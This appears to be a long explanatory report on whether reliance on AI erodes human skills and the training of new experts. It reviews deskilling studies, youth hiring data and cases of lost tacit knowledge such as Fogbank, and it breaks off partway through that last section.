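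## Testing what people can still do without AI

Researchers measure unaided skill by taking the AI away and seeing how well people do the work. Finding something to compare the score with is harder. The best comparison is the same people's performance before they had AI, because only that can show that someone has lost a skill. Many studies instead compare AI users with similar people who worked without it. This shows how much worse the users perform because they used AI, but not whether they ever had the skill.

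By December 2026, several studies had found that people do worse without AI after using it. Randomised experiments support this fairly well over short periods for people who are learning or practising something. The evidence that experienced professionals lose established skills is weaker, and almost nobody has measured how long it takes to regain them.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats deskilling as the most reversible way AI can harm an education, at least in principle, because learners only have to resume the practice that AI displaced. It also treats deskilling as the most visible harm, because assessments that once showed competence start to show decline. But assessments can reveal this decline only where people are still tested without AI.

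Repeated tests of the same people measure decline, so they miss anyone who never learned the skill. A hospital could test its consultants every year and find no decline even though each group of trainees knows less than the one before. Detecting this requires comparing people at the same career stage in different years, such as third-year trainees in 2026 and in 2031.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why existing data do not settle whether AI is reducing how much people learn. Usage records cover huge numbers of people but mostly show how they use abilities they already have. Controlled experiments can measure how people develop new ones, but only in small groups. According to the paper, a large decline in learning could therefore go unrecorded, though current evidence does not prove that one is happening.

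### Experienced professionals

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined how often doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on.

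The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, on days with the AI off, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

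The study's main weakness is that it didn't compare these centres with similar ones without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the extra patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even with no change in skill.

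The results from days when the doctors used the AI make this harder to dismiss. On those days they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when they worked unaided before the AI was introduced. An earlier randomised trial had found that the device raises detection by about a fifth, which should have brought the rate to about 34%. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without the AI. A general loss of skill could explain this, but so could a healthier mix of patients.

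The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Their initial rate was unusually high, so some of their drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility about the centres with the highest initial rates. In a round-up by Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against attributing the fall to AI alone.

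Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Such inattention is dangerous for patients, but it might disappear within days if the AI went away for good. Researchers who model the whole drop as forgetting, as Park and colleagues do, are assuming that none of it came from inattention.

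A much longer study of cancer specialists measured much less. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed the first year of an AI tool for planning radiation treatment at a five-site North American hospital system. They worked with 42 people, including seven dosimetrists, who plan how the radiation should reach the tumour. They held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

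Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly. But one dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. A senior oncologist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

The only unaided test was an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan from scratch and took longer than they used to. It had no timed baseline or comparison group. When staff raised concerns, the researchers added a feature to the tool that showed who had decided what and why, and so changed what they were observing. The study is therefore poor evidence of how much skill the experts lost, though it is good evidence of what they notice about themselves.

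It does suggest two easy measurements. A hospital could log how many alternatives its staff draft by hand, a number that changed in this case while every official metric still looked good. It could also adapt a game one physicist invented, in which colleagues bet a coffee on what the AI would produce before they ran it. If staff recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, the hospital could track their judgment over time without switching off the AI. People may try less hard when they know the AI's answer is coming, so this could supplement a test without AI but not replace it.

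People in aviation have long worried about automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. In the hardest condition, the pilots flew by hand from the raw instrument readings. The study recorded how often they strayed significantly from the right speed, altitude or course.

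The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control held up reasonably well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Research from the 1970s found much the same split in pilots returning from a break. Casner and colleagues say these mental skills may survive if pilots stay actively engaged while the automation flies.

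The experiment tested each pilot only once and had no scores from earlier in their careers, so it shows which skills were weak but not when they weakened or whether automation was the cause. It also shows that a single overall score can mislead, because a pilot with excellent manual control but no idea where the aircraft is could still get a respectable average.

The accountants in a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team are a rare case of professionals whose tool really did go away. They had used an automated accounting system, though not an AI one, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, as Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

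### People who are still learning

Experiments on learners give stronger evidence because researchers can decide at random who gets the AI. Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Some students practised mathematics with their books and notes, some used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and others used a tutor version that gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of answers.

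During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the group that used books without AI, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. On a later exam that everyone took without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the book group. The tutor version largely avoided this harm, but its users did no better on the exam than the book group, despite their much higher practice scores. The exam came right after practice, so the trial can't show whether the loss lasted.

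In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues report three shorter experiments with adults. Roughly half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through fraction problems or reading questions. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three final questions. Participants could skip any question, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

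| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is inflated because Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who failed most of the practice problems. This removed many weak participants from the control group but kept those in the AI group, because the AI had solved the problems for them. The second experiment used an unaided pretest to decide whom to drop, and the gap shrank to six points. The difference in skipping in that experiment was small enough to be chance, though it was clear again in the reading experiment.

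People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. But the AI group had missed a round of practice with feedback and had got used to instant answers, and either could have lowered its score. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints.

People who choose to ask for hints may differ from other people in ways the pretest did not pick up, so we can't conclude from their results that asking for hints is safe. The people who ignored the AI altogether evidently did differ, since they solved 89%, while the control group, who had done much the same thing, solved 77%.

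*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial connected with the AI company Anthropic. The participants were 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, and none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

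The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone supervising an AI most needs. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the control group running into more errors and fixing them on their own.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used it. The four people who handed everything to the AI were the quickest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. The four who kept asking it to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and averaged 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and solved their own errors, and they averaged 65%, close to the control group. The best result, 86%, came from people who let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood, but there were only two of them.

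This experiment measures people's failure to learn a skill, so it provides little evidence about whether a Trio expert would forget Trio. A quiz taken within the hour also can't show what anyone remembered a month later. According to Caosun and Aral, a trial by Barcaui found in 2025 that students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered significantly less after 45 days than students who had studied without it.

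### When AI helps people learn

Some AI tools improve unaided performance. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. The hints did at least as well as ones written by human tutors. This is consistent with Bastani's trial, because the participants saw fixed hints and worked examples and had no chatbot to do the problems for them.

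Other designs try to keep people thinking for themselves while they use AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that metacognitive feedback, which draws people's attention to their own thinking, led them to delegate less of it to an AI assistant. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that AI mentoring could help disadvantaged students manage their own studying when its rules barred it from giving answers.

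*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between short and long interventions. This is mildly reassuring about whether harm builds up over time, but even a long intervention in a university course is very short compared with a career.

So AI doesn't have to reduce unaided skill. Whether it does in practice depends on which tools people choose outside experiments. In a logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for AI more often when it was cheaper to ask, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Liu and colleagues doubt that tutor modes and time limits will help much, because people will still be tempted to ask for the answer.

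*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site with no enforced limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. It compared signs of AI use in their practice records with their progress. Ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not hold among people on the rosters of two elite contests that ban AI, one of them for university students. Among newer competitors who reached the university contest, those whose practice had shifted further towards signs of AI use tended to do better without AI.

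The likely explanation is that the contests select for people who use AI to practise more and exclude those who use it to practise less. Using only contest finalists in a warning system would therefore make AI look good for programmers in general, while using only ordinary users would leave out the people most able to teach the skill later.

### The recovery nobody has timed

None of the AI studies above took the AI away for weeks and tested people repeatedly as they got used to working without it. The Polish doctors kept alternating between days with and without AI, so they never had a long stretch of unaided practice. Liu's participants answered three questions and had no follow-up test, so, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours.

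Tracking how quickly the Polish doctors recovered would also help explain why their detection rate fell. If the rate had bounced back within days of losing the AI permanently, inattention would be the likely explanation. A climb over several months would point to lost skill. If the rate had stayed at 22% despite plenty of practice, that would probably mean the mix of patients had changed. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and one without, in random order. Such a trial could show the pace of recovery if the period without AI were long enough and the researchers reported results week by week.

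Hospitals will be reluctant to switch off an AI that they believe finds more cancers. Testing clinicians on recorded cases or in simulators avoids this problem because no patient depends on the answer.

### A test to repeat every year

Jacob Sherson, who directs a research centre on human–AI collaboration, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". Regular testing is the obvious way to detect it sooner. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration expects pilots to keep practising manual flying, and proposes that surgeons likewise have periodic assessments without AI.

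A test for one profession could work as follows:

1. **Draw a random sample** from a register of everyone in the profession. Sample people who trained before AI arrived separately from those who trained after it.
2. **Give each person comparable tasks with and without AI**, in random order. Use recorded or simulated cases with known answers.
3. **Plant errors in some of the AI's work** and see who catches them.
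4. **Arrange unaided practice for a random half of the sample**, perhaps half a day a week for six weeks, then retest everyone.
5. **Repeat the exercise every year**, reusing a set of secret tasks so that a change in the score reflects the people and not the questions.

Standard cases make the test affordable. With real patients, a tester would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 25%. With a scored set of identical cases, the number of people needed each year is roughly

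n = 2(1 − r)(2.8σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores, δ is the fall to be detected and r is the correlation between one year's scores and the next. If σ is 12 points and δ is 3, fresh samples (r = 0) require about 250 people a year. Retesting the same people requires only about 75 if r is 0.7. But people who sit the test every year get better at the test, so a sensible design would keep some and replace the rest.

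The planted errors need careful scoring because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Suppose the test contains 20 faulty AI outputs and 80 correct ones. Anna rejects 18 of the faulty outputs and 40 of the correct ones, while Ben rejects 14 faulty and 4 correct. A standard measure of the ability to tell the two apart is

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct work rejected)

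where z converts a proportion into its position on a normal curve. Anna scores 1.3 and Ben 2.2, so Ben is much the better judge even though he missed more errors. The tester should report both rates too, since in some jobs a missed error is far worse than a false alarm.

The practice stage gives a direct, if rough, estimate of recovery time. Take the hypothetical radiology department whose unaided score had fallen from 88 to 80. Suppose the practising group reaches 84 after six weeks, while the others reach 81 just from having seen the test before. Practice has then added three points and cut the shortfall from eight points to five. If the shortfall keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate, the time needed to reduce it to four points, for a score of 84, is

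6 × ln(4/8) / ln(5/8) ≈ 9 weeks

Reaching 87 would take about six months. This estimate assumes a steady rate, which could easily be wrong, particularly for people who never had the skill, so a second retest would be worth the money. The estimate also depends on knowing the old score of 88. Professions that didn't measure unaided skill before AI arrived will have to use old examination results or the scores of people trained earlier.

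Tests also need to separate effort from ability. In Liu's experiments, payment didn't depend on getting answers right, so a participant who skipped a problem may have been able to solve it. Paying a random half of the sample for correct answers would show how much of a low score comes from not trying. If the bonus closes most of the gap, the profession mainly lacks motivation, which a real emergency might restore.

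Finally, the tester must make sure that people taking the unaided part don't use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The problem went away only when the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A yearly test taken at home would probably hide any decline in unaided skill, because some people would use AI.

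### People who refuse to work without AI

A random sample is useful only if the people selected take part, and METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble with this while measuring how AI affects programmers' speed. Its first study, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. METR recruited 57 developers, including 10 from the first study, for a second study that began that August. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

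Some developers declined to join METR's study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they were holding back certain tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. The raw figures indicated a modest speedup from AI, but METR considers them unreliable because the missing people and tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most.

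Refusals could also bias a test of unaided skill, and nobody knows in which direction. The people who refuse may have lost the most skill, in which case the remaining volunteers make the profession look more capable than it is. They may also be excellent programmers who see no point in working slowly. A tester should at least report the range of possible averages. If 70 out of 100 people take the test and average 80 points, and the other 30 would have averaged anywhere between 50 and 80, the true average lies between 71 and 80, so a drop of several points could go undetected.

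METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Both would suit a skills test. It is also considering assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, but expects more people would then refuse to take part. A licensing body could avoid most of the problem by making the test compulsory.

Refusal to work without AI could also indicate how unwilling people are to go back, though not whether they have lost skill. A developer who avoids a 20-hour job that AI can do in two may still be able to do it by hand. Unwillingness to go back bears directly on the kind of point of no return in which a society could recover but won't make the necessary sacrifices. Shen and Tamkin's participants who secretly used AI were arguably refusing too.

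METR's experience doesn't yet provide a trend. It cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 between the two studies, while AI tools were improving, so some developers may have declined because of the lower pay. Researchers could get a better measure by offering people randomly chosen sums to do a day of their normal work without AI and finding the amount at which half accept. If that amount rose from 1.2 times normal pay to three times normal pay over two years, people in the profession would have become much more reluctant to work without AI, whether or not their skills had declined.

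Testing everyone who accepts would then show what the reluctance means. If people who demand three times their normal pay to work without AI do as well as those who accept 1.2 times, their reluctance is mostly about convenience. If they do worse than they did a few years earlier, and the others don't, it is a sign of lost skill. Reluctance might even be a leading indicator of that loss, since people who avoid working without AI also stop practising. No study has yet followed the same people for long enough to find out.

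## Tracking whether new experts are being trained

A profession can lose the ability to work without AI even if its current members keep their skills, because they eventually retire and too few newcomers may have learned the work to replace them. The number of people starting out gives an earlier warning than the number of experts, which can hold steady for a decade or more after a profession has stopped producing enough successors. By late 2026, studies from the United States, France and Sweden had found young people losing ground in the occupations most exposed to AI, though researchers disagree about how much of the change is due to AI.

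### Fifteen quiet years

Suppose 1,000 people enter a profession every year, stay for 30 years, and count as senior after 15. The profession has 15,000 juniors and 15,000 seniors. Employers halve their intake in year 0 and restore it in year 15.

| Year | Entrants a year | Juniors | Seniors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 (cut from 1,000) | 15,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 12,500 | 15,000 | 27,500 |
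| 15 | 1,000 (restored) | 7,500 | 15,000 | 22,500 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 12,500 | 22,500 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 7,500 | 22,500 |
| 45 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |

For the first 15 years the number of seniors doesn't change, because everyone who becomes senior in that time started before the cut. Average experience even rises, from 15 years to 17.5, because there are fewer beginners. Output may look healthy too. *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a Brookings commentary, argues that today's productivity gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before AI existed, and that these gains may not outlast those experts.

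After employers restore the intake, the number of seniors falls by half over the next 15 years and doesn't return to 15,000 until year 45. It would have been the same until year 30 if they had left the intake at 500, so for those 15 years nobody can tell from the number of seniors that employers have fixed the problem. The total headcount isn't much help either, since it stays at 22,500 while the number of seniors halves.

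Hiring 2,000 people a year from year 15 would not raise the low point, because the newcomers would still need 15 years to become senior. By year 30, each senior would also have four juniors to teach instead of one. Persuading people to retire five years later would do more, leaving 12,500 seniors in year 30.

The junior headcount is a better guide. Both stages last 15 years in this example, so today's juniors are the seniors of 15 years from now. In a real profession some of them leave and some never become good enough, which gives a rough forecast:

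capable seniors in 15 years ≈ juniors today × share who stay × share who become capable

The entry rate changes even earlier, but it is noisy. One bad year means only 500 fewer seniors out of 15,000, while a long run of bad years does serious damage. If employers had reversed the cut after five years, the number of seniors would never have dropped below 12,500.

### Why firms stop training

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) explains how sensible firms could stop training new experts. Firms hired juniors for work such as gathering information, drafting standard documents and running basic analyses, and juniors learned the profession by doing it. Nobody had to care about the profession's future, because training was a by-product of ordinary business. Lovett calls the need for junior labour "the hidden governance mechanism". If AI does the junior work, firms lose their reason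 to hire juniors, and the training stops as well.

A firm that stops training can still recruit experts trained by other firms. Suppose it saves £50,000 by leaving a junior post empty, and an expert trained in that post would have been worth £500,000 to the profession's 100 equal-sized firms. The firm's share of that loss is £5,000, so it gains £45,000 overall, while the profession as a whole loses £450,000. Lovett compares this to Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of herders who overgraze a shared pasture, but accepts the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities often manage such resources well.

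In the example, seniors don't become scarce until after year 15. Only then can they demand higher pay, which gives firms a reason to train again, and anyone hired in response won't be senior until year 30 at the earliest. Lovett estimates a similar delay for real professions. If firms began cutting junior posts in 2023, the shortage of experienced people would appear between about 2030 and 2045.

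Lovett thinks firms will still need those experts because somebody has to check the AI's output. *Surface* checking means looking for contradictions, nonsense and broken formatting, and people can learn it just by using AI. *Substantive* checking means recognising an answer that looks right but isn't, such as code that runs but will be very hard to maintain, or a diagnosis that fits the symptoms but ignores something particular about the patient. Lovett argues that this takes knowledge of the field. A firm left with only surface checkers would find few errors and might conclude that its AI was working well.

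Lovett supports the distinction with a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute. In it, 80.7% of participants noticed errors in an AI's recommendations, yet participants kept following its bad advice. But people who notice an error and still follow the advice may lack confidence rather than knowledge. Lovett acknowledges that deference plays a role, and more training in the subject wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

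The argument applies only where AI does the tasks novices used to learn from, people can't easily learn the same things outside work, and firms rely on a shared pool of experts they can hire from without having helped to train them. Nursing and the building trades are less vulnerable because novices learn them largely with their hands.

Among the professions that qualify, Lovett expects faster losses where AI can do more of the novices' work and where that work splits easily into separate tasks. Regulation, strong professional associations and the risk of visible disasters should slow the losses. Software engineering, financial analysis and legal research should therefore suffer sooner than medicine. If the training of doctors deteriorated as quickly as that of programmers, at similar levels of AI use, that would count against the theory.

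The paper is conceptual and has no data of its own. Lovett describes the depletion of whole professions as a prediction and says most still look healthy. Lovett is less cautious about individuals, and treats the gap between assisted performance and independent ability as established. That view is based partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result has other possible explanations.

### Young people in exposed jobs

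The most detailed evidence on entry comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that use ADP for payroll. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

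The headline figure, which combines these changes, is that employment of young people in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Among young people, it came from less hiring, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where people mostly use it to support their own work.

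If the 11% fall applied to the imaginary profession and lasted for a generation, the profession would end up with about 13,350 seniors instead of 15,000, a real loss but far from a collapse. We can infer little from this about any particular profession, though, because the exposed occupations include customer service as well as software development, and fewer call-centre jobs need not mean fewer future experts in anything. Someone tracking expertise has to look at one occupation at a time, as Lovett also recommends.

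*Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported a similar pattern. Since November 2022, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds had fallen by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap was smaller for older workers. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

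The French figure of 28.3% is larger than the American 11%, but it measures hires rather than people in jobs. If 1,000 young accountants each change employer every two years, there are 500 hires a year. If they start moving every three years, hires fall by a third, although the same 1,000 people are still learning accountancy. Something like this may be happening in France, where contract terminations have also fallen. A better indicator would count people of any age starting their first job in a profession, which would exclude job changes and include late starters.

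Statistics Canada reached a more reassuring conclusion in November 2026, as MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. If youth hiring fell about as much in jobs with little exposure to AI as in those with a lot, AI could not be the main cause. Royer and Tapp (2026) find in *The Weakest Link* that Canada's weak youth labour market has hit teenagers hardest, with unemployment among 15- to 19-year-olds above 20% by mid-2026. Few of these teenagers would have been training as lawyers or engineers, so a youth average can hide either better or worse conditions for professional trainees.

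Statistics Canada's earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Entry-level jobs could still be falling sharply. In the American data, 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of workers, so an 11% fall in their jobs would reduce total employment by only about 1%.

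### Causes other than AI

Vacancies in the American occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release (Iscenko and Millet, 2026). Iscenko and Millet think the later fall in employment was the delayed result of a hiring freeze that had already begun. The Bank of Canada likewise finds that unemployment risk in highly exposed occupations began rising in 2019, mainly because workers had difficulty getting hired.

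An earlier downturn explains the start of the decline better than its persistence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. They also report how far the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks when they allow for other differences:

| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
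| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

The last of these is small enough to be due to chance. The adjustment for education is hard to interpret. Graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, but AI may also be hurting them because it does the kind of work they do. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

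Remote work is a plausible contributor to youth unemployment because it may weaken employers' incentive to hire young people, according to *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026). In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people to get their first job* (2026) attributes the overall decline in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy, but finds young people losing ground in AI-related fields. Employers' own explanations don't help much, because some blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons, according to the French Treasury, DG Trésor.

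Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't gives better evidence of whether AI reduces junior employment. ProMarket describes a study by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of roughly 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. Junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, while senior employment barely changed. However, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

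The cause of a fall in hiring matters less for a warning system than it does for economists. A cohort that never entered a profession will be missing in 15 years whether AI, interest rates or remote work kept it out. The cause mainly affects the forecast, because hiring will probably recover with the economy if a recession reduced it, but probably not if AI is doing the work.

### Learning that headcount misses

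A profession can keep hiring and still fail to train new experts. Lovett warns that juniors who use AI can produce good work without the struggle through which earlier generations learned. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, likewise argues that tools that help novices perform like experts also make them less likely to become experts.

In the stock-and-flow example, suppose employers keep hiring 1,000 people a year, but from year 0 only half of the new hires ever learn to do the work without AI. By year 30 the profession has 15,000 people with senior titles, but only 7,500 of them can do a senior's job unaided. Permanently halving the intake would leave the same number of capable seniors, but here no employment figure changes.

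Lovett therefore proposes research that combines headcounts with tests of how well people work unaided and catch plausible errors, comparing groups with different amounts of experience and exposure to AI. Nobody has validated these measures as a set. The table adapts several of them and uses the example to show when each would change.

| Indicator | When it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
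| First-time entrants a year | At once | Recessions move it too |
| Junior hiring against AI adoption, firm by firm | At once | Adopters may differ in other ways |
| Juniors per senior | Falls from 1.0 to 0.83 in five years | Misses shallow learning |
| Unaided score after three years in the job | After three years | Needs a test with AI switched off |
| Share of plausible AI errors that juniors catch | After a few years | Deference can look like ignorance |
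| Number of seniors | After 15 years | Too late to prevent a shortage |

The ratio of juniors to seniors is useful when there are no records of how many people entered a profession each year, because a profession's age structure roughly reflects its past recruitment. COBOL programmers are a familiar example of an ageing workforce. A high average age is only a reason to investigate further, though, since people enter some professions late.

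### Other ways to make experts, or no need for them

Junior jobs may not be the only way to produce experts. AI tutors and simulators could give trainees concentrated practice on difficult cases, and Lovett leaves open whether AI mentoring or revived apprenticeships might replace the training that entry-level jobs used to provide. If a better method made people senior in seven years, and employers adopted it when they restored the intake in year 15, the number of seniors would fall only to 11,500 and return to 15,000 by year 29 instead of year 45.

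There is still little evidence that AI can train new experts. The AI tutor in Bastani's school trial avoided harm, but students who used it did no better on exams than those who used books. Lovett cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better when the workflow made them engage with the AI's reasoning, but this doesn't show that they learned to work without it. Someone also has to pay for the training. Junior employees' work used to cover some of the cost of training them, but time in a simulator earns a firm nothing, and the trainee may leave for a competitor.

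If these methods succeed, fewer junior jobs will no longer imply growing dependence, so a warning system should count how many people reach the unaided standard each year by any route. Professions could still come to depend on AI for teaching. A profession that relied on an AI for all its teaching could not train successors if it lost that AI. It would still have its existing experts for up to 30 years, which is a long time to rebuild human teaching, and simulators that work without the AI would help.

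A more radical reply is that AI may stop needing human checkers. Lovett concedes that the argument would then no longer apply and the problem would become job losses. AI is improving so fast that this could happen in many fields before today's entrants become senior. Training 1,000 people a year for work that no longer exists would waste a good part of their careers.

Dependence would still deepen, because people would have even less reason to keep the skill. The number of experts a society needs would then depend on how much work it wants to be able to do without AI. If AI lets each senior oversee twice as much work, 7,500 seniors are enough while it is running, but doing the same work without it would still take 15,000.

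Someone also has to establish that AI's work no longer needs checking. In weather forecasting this is easy, because anyone can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather. A badly designed bridge may stand for decades before it fails, so judging the design takes engineers. If the profession stops training engineers because it assumes AI will be good enough, and that turns out to be wrong, producing new senior engineers will take another 15 years.

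## What lost crafts and forgotten know-how show about recovery

In the earlier example, producing new senior staff takes 15 years if somebody is left to teach them. If nobody is left, the best evidence about recovery comes from things that people stopped making and later wanted back. These cases give rough dates and costs for recovery. They are a biased sample, though, because people seldom document the loss of something nobody missed, and the best-recorded recovery attempts tend to be the successful ones.

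### What documents leave out

An engineer can write down a furnace's temperature but may find it much harder to explain how she knows a casting is about to crack. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* borrows the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of such *tacit knowledge* as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so documents alone can't pass it on. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, give the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain, and which nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions.

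Tacit knowledge lasts only while people practise it and teach others, whereas written knowledge lasts as long as somebody keeps the documents and can understand them. Once tacit knowledge is gone, people have to rediscover it by trial and error. MacKenzie (1996) argues in *Knowing Machines* that this is not necessarily easier than the first time. People also may not know whether they have succeeded. Archaeologists have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools, for example, but they can't be sure that they strike the stone as the original makers did.

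### Fogbank

The United States had to relearn how to make a classified material called Fogbank. It is a component of the W76, a submarine-launched nuclear warhead manufactured between 1978 and 1987, according to *Chasing Fogbank* (Desmond, 2016). In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the stockpile, began a programme to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank.

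According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and only a pilot plant for making small test quantities was still standing.

The NNSA knew all this from the start and ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant by March 2005, which would leave two years for trial runs, and to relearn the process in the pilot plant in the meantime. It also planned to consider an easier substitute.

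The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at its Tennessee site in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The agency also moved money from the pilot plant to other weapons in 2003 and didn't restore it until 2004. The agency dropped the substitute partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before, even though its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

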